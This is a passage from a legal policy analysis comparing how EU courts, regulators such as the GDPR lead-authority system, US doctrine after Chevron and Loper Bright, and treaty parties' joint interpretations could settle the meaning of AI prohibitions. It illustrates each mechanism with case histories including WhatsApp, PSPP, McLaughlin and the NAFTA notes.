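The rule is stricter when a court doubts that an EU act is valid. In *Foto-Frost*, the Court of Justice (1987) held that national courts may consider the validity of such an act but only the CJEU may declare it invalid. A national judge who thought an AI prohibition went beyond the EU's powers would therefore have to refer the question and could not free a local developer from the ban. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer* (2005) points out that this obligation comes purely from case law, not the Treaties. Rival states would be unlikely to let a new AI court give itself such a power, so the drafters of a treaty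 would have to include it.

### When a court wrongly fails to refer

People harmed by a last-instance court's error can sue the state if the rule the court broke was intended to give them rights, the breach was sufficiently serious, and it directly caused their loss. In two judgments of 8 September 2026, the CJEU held that a failure to refer never meets these conditions on its own, although it can help show that another breach was serious.

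One claimant was a Romanian farmer whose national court had refused to refer a question about agricultural aid. He could not rely on the rule at issue, because its only purpose was to protect the EU's finances. The other claimants had worked for the Portuguese airline Air Atlantis, which dismissed them in 1993. Portugal's Supreme Court refused to refer their case in 2009, and the CJEU ruled in 2015 that it should have done so. In 2026, 33 years after the dismissals, the CJEU listed factors suggesting that the breach was serious enough for compensation and left the final decision to the Portuguese court.

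The farmer's case could limit compensation for breaches of some AI red lines. Employees could plausibly show that a ban on emotion recognition at work gives them rights, because it protects an identifiable group. But a ban on self-replicating systems protects the public at large, so a court might decide that it gives no particular person a right to compensation. Compensation could then be hardest to obtain under the prohibitions meant to prevent the greatest harm.

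Other sanctions for failing to refer include review by constitutional courts, which Lacchi's *Review by Constitutional Courts of the Obligation of National Courts* describes in a number of member states, and proceedings by the Commission against the state. In 2018 the Commission won a case against France over its highest administrative court's failure to refer.

The CJEU's *Monthly Case-Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that individual judges who give reasons for not referring a case cannot incur liability solely because they refused. The question arose in a case about fuel warehouses. Italy's Council of State thought the national rules complied with EU law but referred the case a second time, partly because its judges risked personal liability under Italian law if they refused.

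### From a national authority to Luxembourg

Suppose a market surveillance authority relies on the Commission's guidelines to fine the insurer from the previous section for social scoring. The insurer challenges the fine in a national court, arguing that spending habits are relevant to insurance risk, so the bank data do not come from an "unrelated" context.

The guidelines do not bind the court, and the Commission has said it may revise them in light of new case law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports. A first-instance judge could therefore accept the Commission's example, reject it or refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the case reached a court of last instance without a reference, that court would have to refer the question or justify an exception. A ruling by the Court of Justice would override the guidelines and bind courts in every member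 state.

The Commission can also settle disputes between national authorities. Under Article 81 of the AI Act, when one authority restricts a system for breaching Article 5, an authority in another member state may object within 30 days. The Commission has 60 days from the original notification to decide whether the measure was justified. If it was, the other member states must take appropriate restrictive measures too. A company directly affected by the decision could ask the EU's General Court to annul it, with an appeal to the CJEU on points of law. Under *Foto-Frost*, a national court could not declare the decision invalid.

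Both routes begin after a regulator has acted. A developer has the money and the motive to appeal against a strict reading, but a lax reading usually produces no decision for anyone to challenge. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority, but it does not itself provide an appeal when the authority does nothing, so a complainant has to rely on national law. The Commission could sue the member state, but that takes years. The CJEU may therefore hear many more claims that authorities have read Article 5 too broadly than too narrowly. This imbalance would affect which errors the court can correct, even if it did not bias its rulings.

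No reference on Article 5 appears to have reached the CJEU by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, knew of only two references that invoke the Act's substantive provisions, C-806/24 and C-245/25. Both concern Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, and Smith thought that neither could succeed on that basis yet.

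The first preliminary reference on the AI Act came from a court in Sofia in November 2024, after a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) lists some of the court's 17 questions, including whether a judge can make the company hand over its source code. The court asked about Article 86 of the Act almost two years before it was due to apply, in August 2026.

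### The length of a reference

References that the CJEU completed in 2025 took 16.9 months on average, according to its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. That figure excludes the authority's investigation, the earlier stages in the national courts and the time the national court then needs to apply the answer.

References can follow two faster procedures. In 2025, expedited references took an average of 7.4 months and urgent ones 3.4 months. The urgent procedure covers asylum, borders, and police and judicial cooperation, so most disputes under the AI Act would not qualify. The expedited procedure is open to any subject, but the CJEU seldom allows it. Between 2021 and 2025 it granted 15 requests, including a few outside the reference procedure, and refused 159.

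AI developers release models on a much shorter cycle. If a court had referred a question about OpenAI's GPT-4o on the day of its release in May 2024, and the reference had taken the average time, the court would have received an answer in October 2025. By then OpenAI had released o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.

The comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because an interpretation can also apply to later models. A ruling that "capable" includes abilities found only in tests would apply to GPT-5 as much as to GPT-4o. The delay matters most before the first ruling, when companies may release several generations of models under a reading that later turns out to be wrong. Protective measures can limit the damage, but a national judge has to order them without knowing what the rule means. A late ruling can still stop social scoring and support compensation, but it can't undo the release of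 weights for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### The German court's refusal in 2020

The CJEU's authority also depends on national courts accepting its answers. The best-known refusal came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks had been buying government bonds since 2015. German claimants argued that the programme went beyond monetary policy, the ECB's only mandate. The German court referred the question to the CJEU in 2017, and the CJEU upheld the programme in December 2018.

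On 5 May 2020, the German court voted seven to one not to follow that answer. It held that the CJEU had not properly examined whether the ECB had weighed the programme's economic side effects against its monetary aims. It called this part of the ruling incomprehensible and concluded that the CJEU had exceeded the powers the member states had given it (acted *ultra vires*). Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate. Three days later, the CJEU replied in a press release that it alone could rule an act of an EU institution contrary to EU law, the principle of *Foto-Frost*.

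Politicians and central bankers defused the conflict without either court backing down. The ECB let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament, and in July 2020 the parliament declared itself satisfied. The Bundesbank never stopped buying bonds. The constitutional court rejected applications to enforce its judgment in April 2021. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law (its priority over conflicting national law) and promised to do what it could to prevent a repetition. The government had no power to make its constitutional court withdraw the judgment, which still stands.

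The CJEU's reading prevailed in practice because the German government and parliament wanted the programme to continue, and because the ECB could offer documents without conceding that a national court had authority over it. An AI prohibition might not have such support, because a government might welcome a ruling by its constitutional court that freed a national champion from a red line.

National courts can also use the preliminary reference procedure to resist a CJEU ruling. In 2015, the CJEU told Italian judges to disregard national time limits on prosecution that let serious tax fraud go unpunished. Italy's Constitutional Court objected that defendants could not have foreseen this and sent a second reference in 2017. The CJEU then accepted that judges need not disregard the limits where doing so would violate the principle that the law must define crimes and penalties in advance. The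 same objection could arise over a vague AI prohibition with criminal penalties, and a second reference would let a national court raise it without openly defying the CJEU.

Hungary is an example of slower resistance. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes a system in which security agencies can label a foreigner a threat on classified grounds. Neither the foreigner nor the immigration authority may see those grounds, yet the agencies' opinion binds the authority. In 2013, in a case about EU citizens, the CJEU ruled that states may restrict the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary. Despite this ruling, Matevžič's organisation, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, has spent seven years litigating and campaigning against the system. Red lines on surveillance or military AI would give governments similar reasons to withhold the evidence a court needs.

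### An AI treaty among rival states

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) depends partly on compulsory jurisdiction, which would be difficult to reproduce in a treaty between the United States, China and the EU. EU members accept the CJEU's jurisdiction when they join and cannot withdraw from it in a single dispute. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the mid-1980s, after the court agreed to hear a case Nicaragua had brought against it. China and Russia have made no such general commitment.

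Primacy is also missing. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts unless Congress made it domestic law. Texas then executed José Medellín, one of the Mexican prisoners whose convictions the international court had ordered the United States to review.

National courts must also be willing to refer questions. Even inside the EU, their habits vary widely. In a commentary on the 2025 statistics, Gaudissart, the CJEU's deputy registrar, counts 110 references from Italian courts and only 17 from French ones. In China, courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a judge would be unlikely to invite foreigners to rule on a state-backed AI programme. Chinese law does contain a kind of preliminary reference. Before giving final judgment, Hong Kong's courts must send certain questions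 about the territory's Basic Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, whose interpretation binds them. Beijing has the final say under that arrangement and would lose it under an AI court.

The EU would have its own difficulties because the CJEU guards its position as the final interpreter of EU law. In 1991, it rejected a proposed court for the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to some non-members. It has also issued two opinions that blocked the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights. Gaudissart notes that the second found the draft accession agreement incompatible with the EU treaties, and that the Commission asked for an opinion on a revised text in November 2025. A treaty court that ruled on what the EU's own AI prohibitions mean would probably face the same objection.

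Negotiators could settle for optional references with non-binding answers. After the 1991 opinion, the non-EU members of the EEA set up the EFTA Court, which now serves Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Their courts may ask it for an advisory opinion but have no strict duty to do so. National judges usually follow these opinions, but the arrangement depends on someone noticing the question. For years, Norwegian authorities misread EEA rules on taking sickness and care benefits abroad, and courts convicted dozens of people of benefit fraud, sending some to prison. The Supreme Court asked the EFTA Court about the rules only in 2020, after the scandal had become public.

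For an AI treaty, an optional reference would place little burden on states and could help regulators who want a common reading of a technical term such as "self-replication". The treaty could improve on the EFTA model by letting regulators and safety institutes also ask questions, before a model's release and without waiting for a lawsuit. It could also require a state that departs from an opinion to publish its reasons, much as *Remling* requires of courts that do not refer. A government that had already chosen a lax reading to protect its developers could still refuse to ask, or publish its reasons and keep its reading.

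## Lead regulators and the end of Chevron deference in the United States

A lead interpreter is a body that interprets a rule first, and whose interpretation others follow unless it is replaced through a set procedure. Its main attraction is that a regulator in this role can publish its interpretation of a prohibition in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a dispute, and by then a developer may have released the model.

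Regulators also employ technical staff. In her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan asks when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a public health statute. She writes that she knows few judges who would feel confident answering, but that the Food and Drug Administration probably has scores of scientists who could. In the hypothetical dispute over biological weapons, biologists would likewise know better than judges whether success at one laboratory stage predicts success at the rest.

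A regulator can also revise its reading quickly. If users found an easy way to remove a model's safeguards, the regulator could announce that future tests must ignore those safeguards, while a court would have to wait for another case. The EU gives regulators a lead role in data protection. American courts gave federal agencies a similar role for forty years, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

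### How the EU designates a lead authority

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, every EU member state has its own data protection authority. When a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop, because the company deals mainly with one regulator. A contested case goes through five steps:

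1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, either to the finding on whether the company broke the law or to the proposed penalty. Silence counts as agreement and binds them.
3. The lead authority revises its draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities.
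4. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two in a complex case. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision within a month and must follow the Board's ruling.

The lead regulator's reading therefore prevails by default, and other regulators must give reasons to displace it. The Board rules only on the points they raise.

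### The WhatsApp decision

Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 over whether the company told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it circulated a draft decision with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, and Ireland referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board in June 2021. The Board instructed Ireland to reassess and increase the fine, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, and the final fine was €225 million.

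The Board also changed how Ireland applied the law to WhatsApp. The app collected phone numbers from users' address books, including those of people who had never joined, and converted them into shortened codes. The Irish draft treated the codes as no longer being personal data. In *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), the European Data Protection Board held that the codes were still personal data because the people behind them remained identifiable. GRC World Forums reported that Ireland also had to add a finding that WhatsApp had not properly described its "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using data without consent.

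If the Irish regulator had issued these interpretations alone, they would have bound nobody outside Ireland. The Board settled them in eight weeks, far less than an average preliminary reference takes. But the whole case took almost three years from the opening of the investigation to the fine, so a lead regulator can act before harm occurs only if it publishes its interpretation before there is a violation to punish.

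Judicial review took longer still. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, but the court refused to hear the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that refusal in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) and sent the case back for a ruling on the merits. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the Board is an "unelected authority" whose decisions directly affect businesses and people. More than four years after the fine, no EU court had decided whether the Board had read the law correctly.

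### Do companies choose a lenient lead?

Ireland is the lead regulator for most of the American technology giants because their EU head offices are there, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026). Critics complain that companies can choose their regulator by choosing where to settle, and that a small country has reason to be lenient with large employers. The low fine in the Irish draft is consistent with that complaint but does not prove the motive.

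Defenders of the system can cite the same case. Ireland's regulator led the WhatsApp case, but the final fine was more than four times the top of the range it had proposed, so the objections removed most of the benefit of having a lenient regulator.

That protection depends on the lead regulator producing a draft. If it investigates slowly or not at all, the others have nothing to object to. The GDPR provides a partial remedy by letting another authority impose urgent measures in its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which takes part in the system from outside the EU, temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising under this rule in July 2023. That October, the Board instructed Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

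Sympathetic lead regulators would be a harder problem for an AI treaty. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and their own governments would be their lead regulators, so they wouldn't need to move to get a sympathetic one. Both governments would also have to accept that a board could outvote them. Negotiators could instead assign lead regulators by subject, with one institute interpreting the ban on help with biological weapons for every developer. No company could then change its lead regulator by moving its headquarters, although states would still have to agree on the institute.

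### Chevron's two steps

American courts gave agencies a lead role in interpreting statutes without creating a separate body to do it. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat an entire plant as one source, so a company could avoid needing a permit by offsetting new emissions from one machine with cuts elsewhere in the plant. An environmental group argued that each machine was a source. In Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading using a two-step test.

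Under Chevron, a court first used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to determine whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judges would have chosen another.

Supporters valued this deference partly because it kept federal law uniform, an argument the legal scholar Peter Strauss made in 1987. Each regional federal appeals court, or circuit, binds only the lower courts in its own group of states, and the Supreme Court hears too few cases to correct every disagreement. Suppose Congress banned AI models that give "substantial" help with biological weapons. The circuit covering California might prefer a strict reading, while the circuit covering Texas might prefer a lax one. Under Chevron, both would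 have had to accept any reasonable reading by the responsible agency, so a developer would have faced one rule nationwide.

The justices in Loper Bright disagreed about whether Chevron deference had made judges' interpretations more uniform. Justice Kagan cited a study of the appeals courts in which judges agreed with one another more often under Chevron than when they decided a statute's meaning afresh. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called this hardly surprising because judges who reach Chevron's second step tend to agree that the agency wins. In his view, this did not show whether judges agree on which statutes are ambiguous. He added that a uniform interpretation has little value if it is wrong.

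Roberts's last point applies especially strongly to a red line, because a uniformly lax reading would leave everyone exposed. But he assumed that courts would replace the wrong reading with the right one. If they replace it with several different readings, some will be wrong too.

### What Loper Bright overruled and what it kept

Fishing companies brought Loper Bright because they objected to paying for the observers they had to carry on some voyages. The U.S. Supreme Court used the case to overrule Chevron by six votes to three. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". It concluded that judges must find a statute's single best meaning themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain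 good law.

Courts still give some weight to agencies' readings under Skidmore v. Swift (1944). A court considers how thoroughly the agency examined the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. A reading may be especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. A court would give more weight to a regulator that had tested models for years and always took their safeguards into account than to one that changed its method after an election, though it could reject either reading.

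An agency has more latitude when Congress expressly delegates discretion to it. The majority's examples included statutes that let an agency define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, and statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. If Congress banned "substantial help, as defined by regulations of the Secretary of Commerce", the Secretary could choose a threshold and a court would not substitute its own.

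If Congress wrote only "substantial help", lawyers could argue over whether an agency or a court should decide what counts. Justice Kagan's dissent gives the example of a law requiring "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. She considers the number of flights this allows to be a policy choice for an agency. A judge following the majority might agree that "substantial" is flexible enough to give the agency discretion, or might decide the word's best meaning without deferring to the agency.

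The choice also determines how easily anyone can update the rule. Under Chevron, an agency could replace one reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute with another, sometimes even after a court had read the text differently. Now, once the Supreme Court has fixed the best meaning of a term, an agency without delegated power has to ask Congress to amend the statute. If Congress wants a regulator to keep revising an AI prohibition, it therefore has to give the regulator that power in the statute.

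### AI voices in robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids certain calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented. Because of the consent exception, this isn't a red line in the strict sense, but it is an existing prohibition that a regulator has applied to AI. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that the agency wanted consumers to keep the Act's protections as the technology changed.

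At that time, the FCC's reading was close to final in much of the country. Under the Hobbs Act, challengers to most FCC orders had to go to an appeals court within 60 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. Seven circuits had held that federal trial courts had to follow those orders in later lawsuits, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

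The Supreme Court rejected that view in June 2025. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued the healthcare company McKesson over unsolicited faxes. During the case, the FCC decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge treated that decision as authoritative and ended the class action. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that district courts must interpret the statute independently while giving the agency's reading appropriate respect (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*). As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) points out, a judge who disagrees with the FCC decides only whether the defendant in that case is liable and does not strike down the FCC's order. The order can therefore stay in force while several courts decline to follow it.

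Courts have used this freedom on other parts of the Act. Soon after the ruling, two district courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day (Troutman Pepper Locke's second advisory, 2025). In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on whether texts are "telephone calls" in private lawsuits under the Do Not Call rules, and held that they are not (Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*). Holland & Knight (2026) note that the decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and that other circuits may disagree.

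Two further rulings are more relevant to AI voices. The Fifth Circuit held in 2026 that the FCC had no authority to require written consent for prerecorded telemarketing calls, so oral consent can be enough, according to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*. The Ninth Circuit had to apply the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" itself, and decided that the ban did not cover a text message containing a video if the recipient had to press play (Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026)).

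No appeals court appears to have ruled on the AI-voice reading yet. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that companies still need consent for AI calls. The statute's wording supports this, because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, regardless of the FCC's view. Courts could split on harder cases, such as a call-centre worker who speaks live while software changes the worker's accent. One judge could treat this as an artificial voice and another as a human voice with a filter, and neither would have to adopt the FCC's answer.

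### How often agencies' readings survive

The best figures from before 2024 come from *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), which examined 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71 per cent of them. Agencies' success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied Chevron than when they did not.

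In *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, Craig (2025) found that in the first six months after the decision, lower federal courts invalidated new rules almost 84 per cent of the time but upheld other agency actions in more than 60 per cent of cases. She cautions that many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without Loper Bright. Several courts also reviewed the same disputed rules, so a few controversies could make up much of the total.

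A longer count, published in June 2026, found a milder effect. For the Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, James Goodwin and Federico Holm reviewed 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months. They counted a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57 per cent, but the rate varied widely with how the court approached the text.

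| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron decision settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best meaning itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |

Agencies won eight of the 15 cases in which courts considered the Skidmore factors, about the same share as in the whole group of 49. Their high success rate under delegated discretion suggests that a legislature can still create a lead interpreter. However, the sample is small, and judges may be more willing to find a delegation when they already agree with the agency.

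Comparing agencies' success rates in court across periods can mislead, because agencies that expect deference may adopt bolder readings of statutes. Their success rate could then stay level while the law changes a great deal. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published federal cases from 1875 to 2020, tries to allow for such effects and finds no consistent link between the deference rule in force and agencies' success. Its explanation is that busy courts defer in routine cases under any rule, and judges who care about a result can usually reach it. If so, the end of Chevron will matter most in contested, high-profile cases, which would probably include disputes over AI red lines.

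### Which American AI rules are most exposed

Export controls on advanced chips are among the rules least affected by the end of Chevron deference. The Commerce Department writes and interprets them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts these functions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, on which Loper Bright is based. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but they have little opportunity to ask a judge for the best reading of a chip rule.

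Consumer protection is more exposed to the end of Chevron deference. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and long-established case law covers companies that lie about what their AI products can do. For a new theory, such as treating a chatbot's emotional manipulation as unfair, the FTC would have to persuade a court on the merits. The FTC's readings may also become less stable. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has ended the rule that protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. If each president installs commissioners who reverse the last reading, the FTC will lose the consistency that leads courts to give its readings weight under Skidmore.

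The FCC's AI-voice ruling is open to challenge in private lawsuits, for the reasons given in McLaughlin. State AI laws differ because Loper Bright interprets a federal statute and does not govern how state courts treat state agencies. Craig found that state courts mostly kept to their own traditions. Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly criticised the decision, while courts in states that do not defer to agencies approved of it. Courts will therefore apply state rules when they judge how the Texas and California attorneys general read state AI laws.

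In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the FCC and FTC to consider federal positions that could displace some of them. *Calibrating Chevron for Preemption* (2023) documents that even under Chevron, courts were inconsistent about deferring to an agency's view that federal law overrides state law. Now such a view can at most persuade a court, which gives states some protection against federal agencies but none against a new statute from Congress.

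### The case for independent judicial reading

Supporters of Loper Bright see the lower success rate as a sign that the ruling is working. Ryan Mulvey argues in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that Chevron encouraged agencies to go beyond what Congress had authorised, and that holding agencies to the text makes legislators take responsibility for difficult choices. The foundation campaigns for limits on regulation, but it relies on the same 91 cases as its opponents. Mulvey considers disagreement among lower courts normal after a landmark ruling and expects the Supreme Court to resolve it eventually.

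Stability is another argument for deference. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* examined two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under Chevron, and found that agencies seldom reversed their positions. This weakens the Loper Bright majority's objection that Chevron let an agency change course as often as it liked while the statute stayed the same. AI policy could be less settled than those regulations, since the last two administrations have disagreed sharply about it.

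The best argument for independent judicial review of red lines is that courts can correct an agency reading that is too lax. In Chevron, deference protected the weaker pollution rule from an environmental group's challenge. In McLaughlin, the FCC had read the ban on junk faxes narrowly, and the party that wanted a broader ban won the right to contest that reading. A court could similarly refuse to follow an agency that read an AI prohibition narrowly to help a domestic developer.

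As in the EU, though, a lax reading is harder to challenge in court than a strict one. A member of the public who fears a dangerous model has to show a concrete personal injury for a federal court to hear the case, and American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A regulator would risk a lawsuit if it published a lax reading, but could usually avoid one if it just took no action against the developer.

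## Binding joint interpretations and the case for leaving the meaning to the parties

When a body misreads a treaty, the parties can correct the error by issuing a joint interpretation, a statement of what a provision means, without changing the text. This is quicker than passing a new statute, which a legislature can do when a court misreads the old one.

Those who want to leave the meaning to the parties argue that a treaty binds states because they consented to it, so a tribunal that adopts a meaning none of them accepts holds them to something they never agreed to. In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice advised in the Jaworzina case that the right to interpret a rule authoritatively belongs to whoever can change or repeal it. For a treaty, that means the parties acting together. EU governments cite this opinion in the European Union's *Declaration on the legal consequences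 of the judgment* (2024). Supporters can add that arbitrators decide one dispute and answer to no electorate, while governments have to deal with the consequences.

There is also a practical argument for letting the parties decide what an AI red line means. Lax readings seldom reach a court, but the parties can correct one without a lawsuit and before the developer releases the model.

### Two legal routes

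The weaker route to a joint interpretation is a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention, which needs no special clause. It carries great weight, but the interpreter still considers it alongside the treaty's text, context and purpose. The stronger route is a treaty clause that makes joint interpretations binding, so a tribunal no longer decides how much weight to give them. The clauses in three trade agreements work differently.

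| | NAFTA (1994–2020) | EU–Canada agreement | WTO Agreement, Article IX:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Free Trade Commission: ministers from Canada, Mexico and the United States | Joint Committee of Canada and the EU | Ministerial Conference or General Council, where every member has a seat |
| Majority | Consensus | Mutual consent | Three-quarters of all members |
| Whom the interpretation binds | Investment tribunals | Investment tribunals | All members |
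| Pending cases | No express rule | The committee may set the date from which the interpretation binds | No express rule |

The CJEU narrowed the EU–Canada clause in a 2019 opinion. It said the EU may not agree to an interpretation that affects disputes already decided or pending before the tribunal.

WTO members do not appear to have ever used Article IX:2, but a dispute over clove cigarettes shows that their joint decisions can affect how a rule is interpreted without it. WTO rules require a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and applying it. At Doha in 2001, ministers decided that this normally means at least six months. The United States later banned clove cigarettes with three months' notice, and Indonesia complained. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the Doha decision was not a formal interpretation, because the responsible council had not first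 recommended it. It still treated the decision as a subsequent agreement and ruled against the United States on this point. The parties to an AI treaty could use the same method to set a numerical threshold for "substantial".

### The NAFTA note of July 2001

Chapter 11 of NAFTA, the former trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, let investors from one of these countries take the government of another to arbitration. Article 1105 promised their investments treatment in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". Governments understood this as the minimum that customary law already required. Within eight months, three tribunals read it more broadly.

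In August 2000, the Metalclad tribunal held Mexico liable partly for a lack of transparency, a duty it took from elsewhere in NAFTA. A Canadian court set that part of the award aside in May 2001. In November 2000, a majority of the S.D. Myers tribunal found that Canada had breached Article 1105 because it had breached NAFTA's separate rule against discrimination.

The third case concerned Pope & Talbot, an Oregon lumber company with operations in Canada. After it brought a claim over export quotas, Canadian officials put it through a "verification review" that involved threats, burdensome demands for documents and misleading memoranda to their minister. In April 2001, the tribunal held that NAFTA required fair treatment in addition to what international law required. It reasoned that the three NAFTA countries had promised this to investors under other treaties, and that NAFTA's most-favoured-nation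 clause would let American, Canadian and Mexican investors claim the same.

The three trade ministers responded on 31 July with the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). They rejected the reasoning in Pope & Talbot by stating that Article 1105 prescribes the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law and that "fair and equitable treatment" requires nothing beyond it. They also rejected the reasoning in Metalclad and S.D. Myers, stating that a breach of another provision does not establish a breach of Article 1105.

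Canada sent the note without comment to the Pope & Talbot tribunal, which had already found Canada liable but had not yet set the damages. *Award in Respect of Damages* (Dervaird, Greenberg and Belman, 2002) records that the arbitrators asked whether Canada, as both the defendant and one of the three states that wrote the note, was acting as judge in its own cause. They also doubted that the note was an interpretation, because Article 1105 referred to "international law" and the ministers had in effect inserted the word "customary", which removes treaties and other sources. Canada's lawyers had told the tribunal that they could find no negotiating record, but in April 2002 Canada produced some 1,500 pages containing more than 40 drafts, none of which used "customary" in this provision.

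The arbitrators wrote that, if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment. They decided they did not have to, because Canada would lose either way. They treated the note as binding, even on the finding they had already made. They then applied the standard Canada wanted, under which only "egregious" conduct is a breach, and found the officials' conduct egregious. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the company received US$407,646 in damages plus interest.

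Later tribunals largely dropped the objection. The ADF tribunal said in 2003 that no source could be more authoritative than all the parties speaking together. The Methanex tribunal said in 2005 that even a far-reaching change did not need a formal amendment if every party agreed to it. In 2010, the Merrill & Ring tribunal still thought the note was closer to an amendment than an interpretation, but accepted that it was binding.

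However, the note did not end the disagreement over what states owed investors, because the ministers had replaced one open-ended standard with another. The Mondev tribunal held in 2002 that customary law had developed along with modern investment treaties, while the Glamis Gold tribunal in 2009 still required egregious and shocking conduct for a breach. If the parties to an AI treaty defined "substantial help" as "help that experts generally regard as significant", regulators would soon disagree about which experts to consult.

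### The Energy Charter declaration of 2024

EU governments tried something similar, but without the treaty's other parties or a clause to make the result binding. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 had 53 parties by the European Commission's count. Article 26 lets an investor from one party take another party to arbitration, and EU investors have often used it against EU states, for example after Spain cut its support for solar power. In its Komstroy judgment of 2021, the CJEU ruled that the article does not cover such disputes. Arbitrators kept hearing the cases, so the Commission proposed a subsequent agreement, which is a recognised form in international law.

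On 26 June 2024, the European Union and 26 of its 27 members declared that Article 26 "cannot and never could" serve as a basis for arbitration between them. The signatories aimed the words "never could" at pending cases and undertook to alert the tribunals concerned to the declaration.

Hungary did not sign. It stated separately that a future amendment could end the use of Article 26 within the EU, so it regarded the same result as a change in the law. The Commission decided in July 2025 to take Hungary to the CJEU, according to Agence Europe's *Energy Charter*. In February 2026, the other 26 states and the EU signed a formal agreement on the same interpretation. It took effect on 25 June, after Sweden and Germany ratified it, according to the Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

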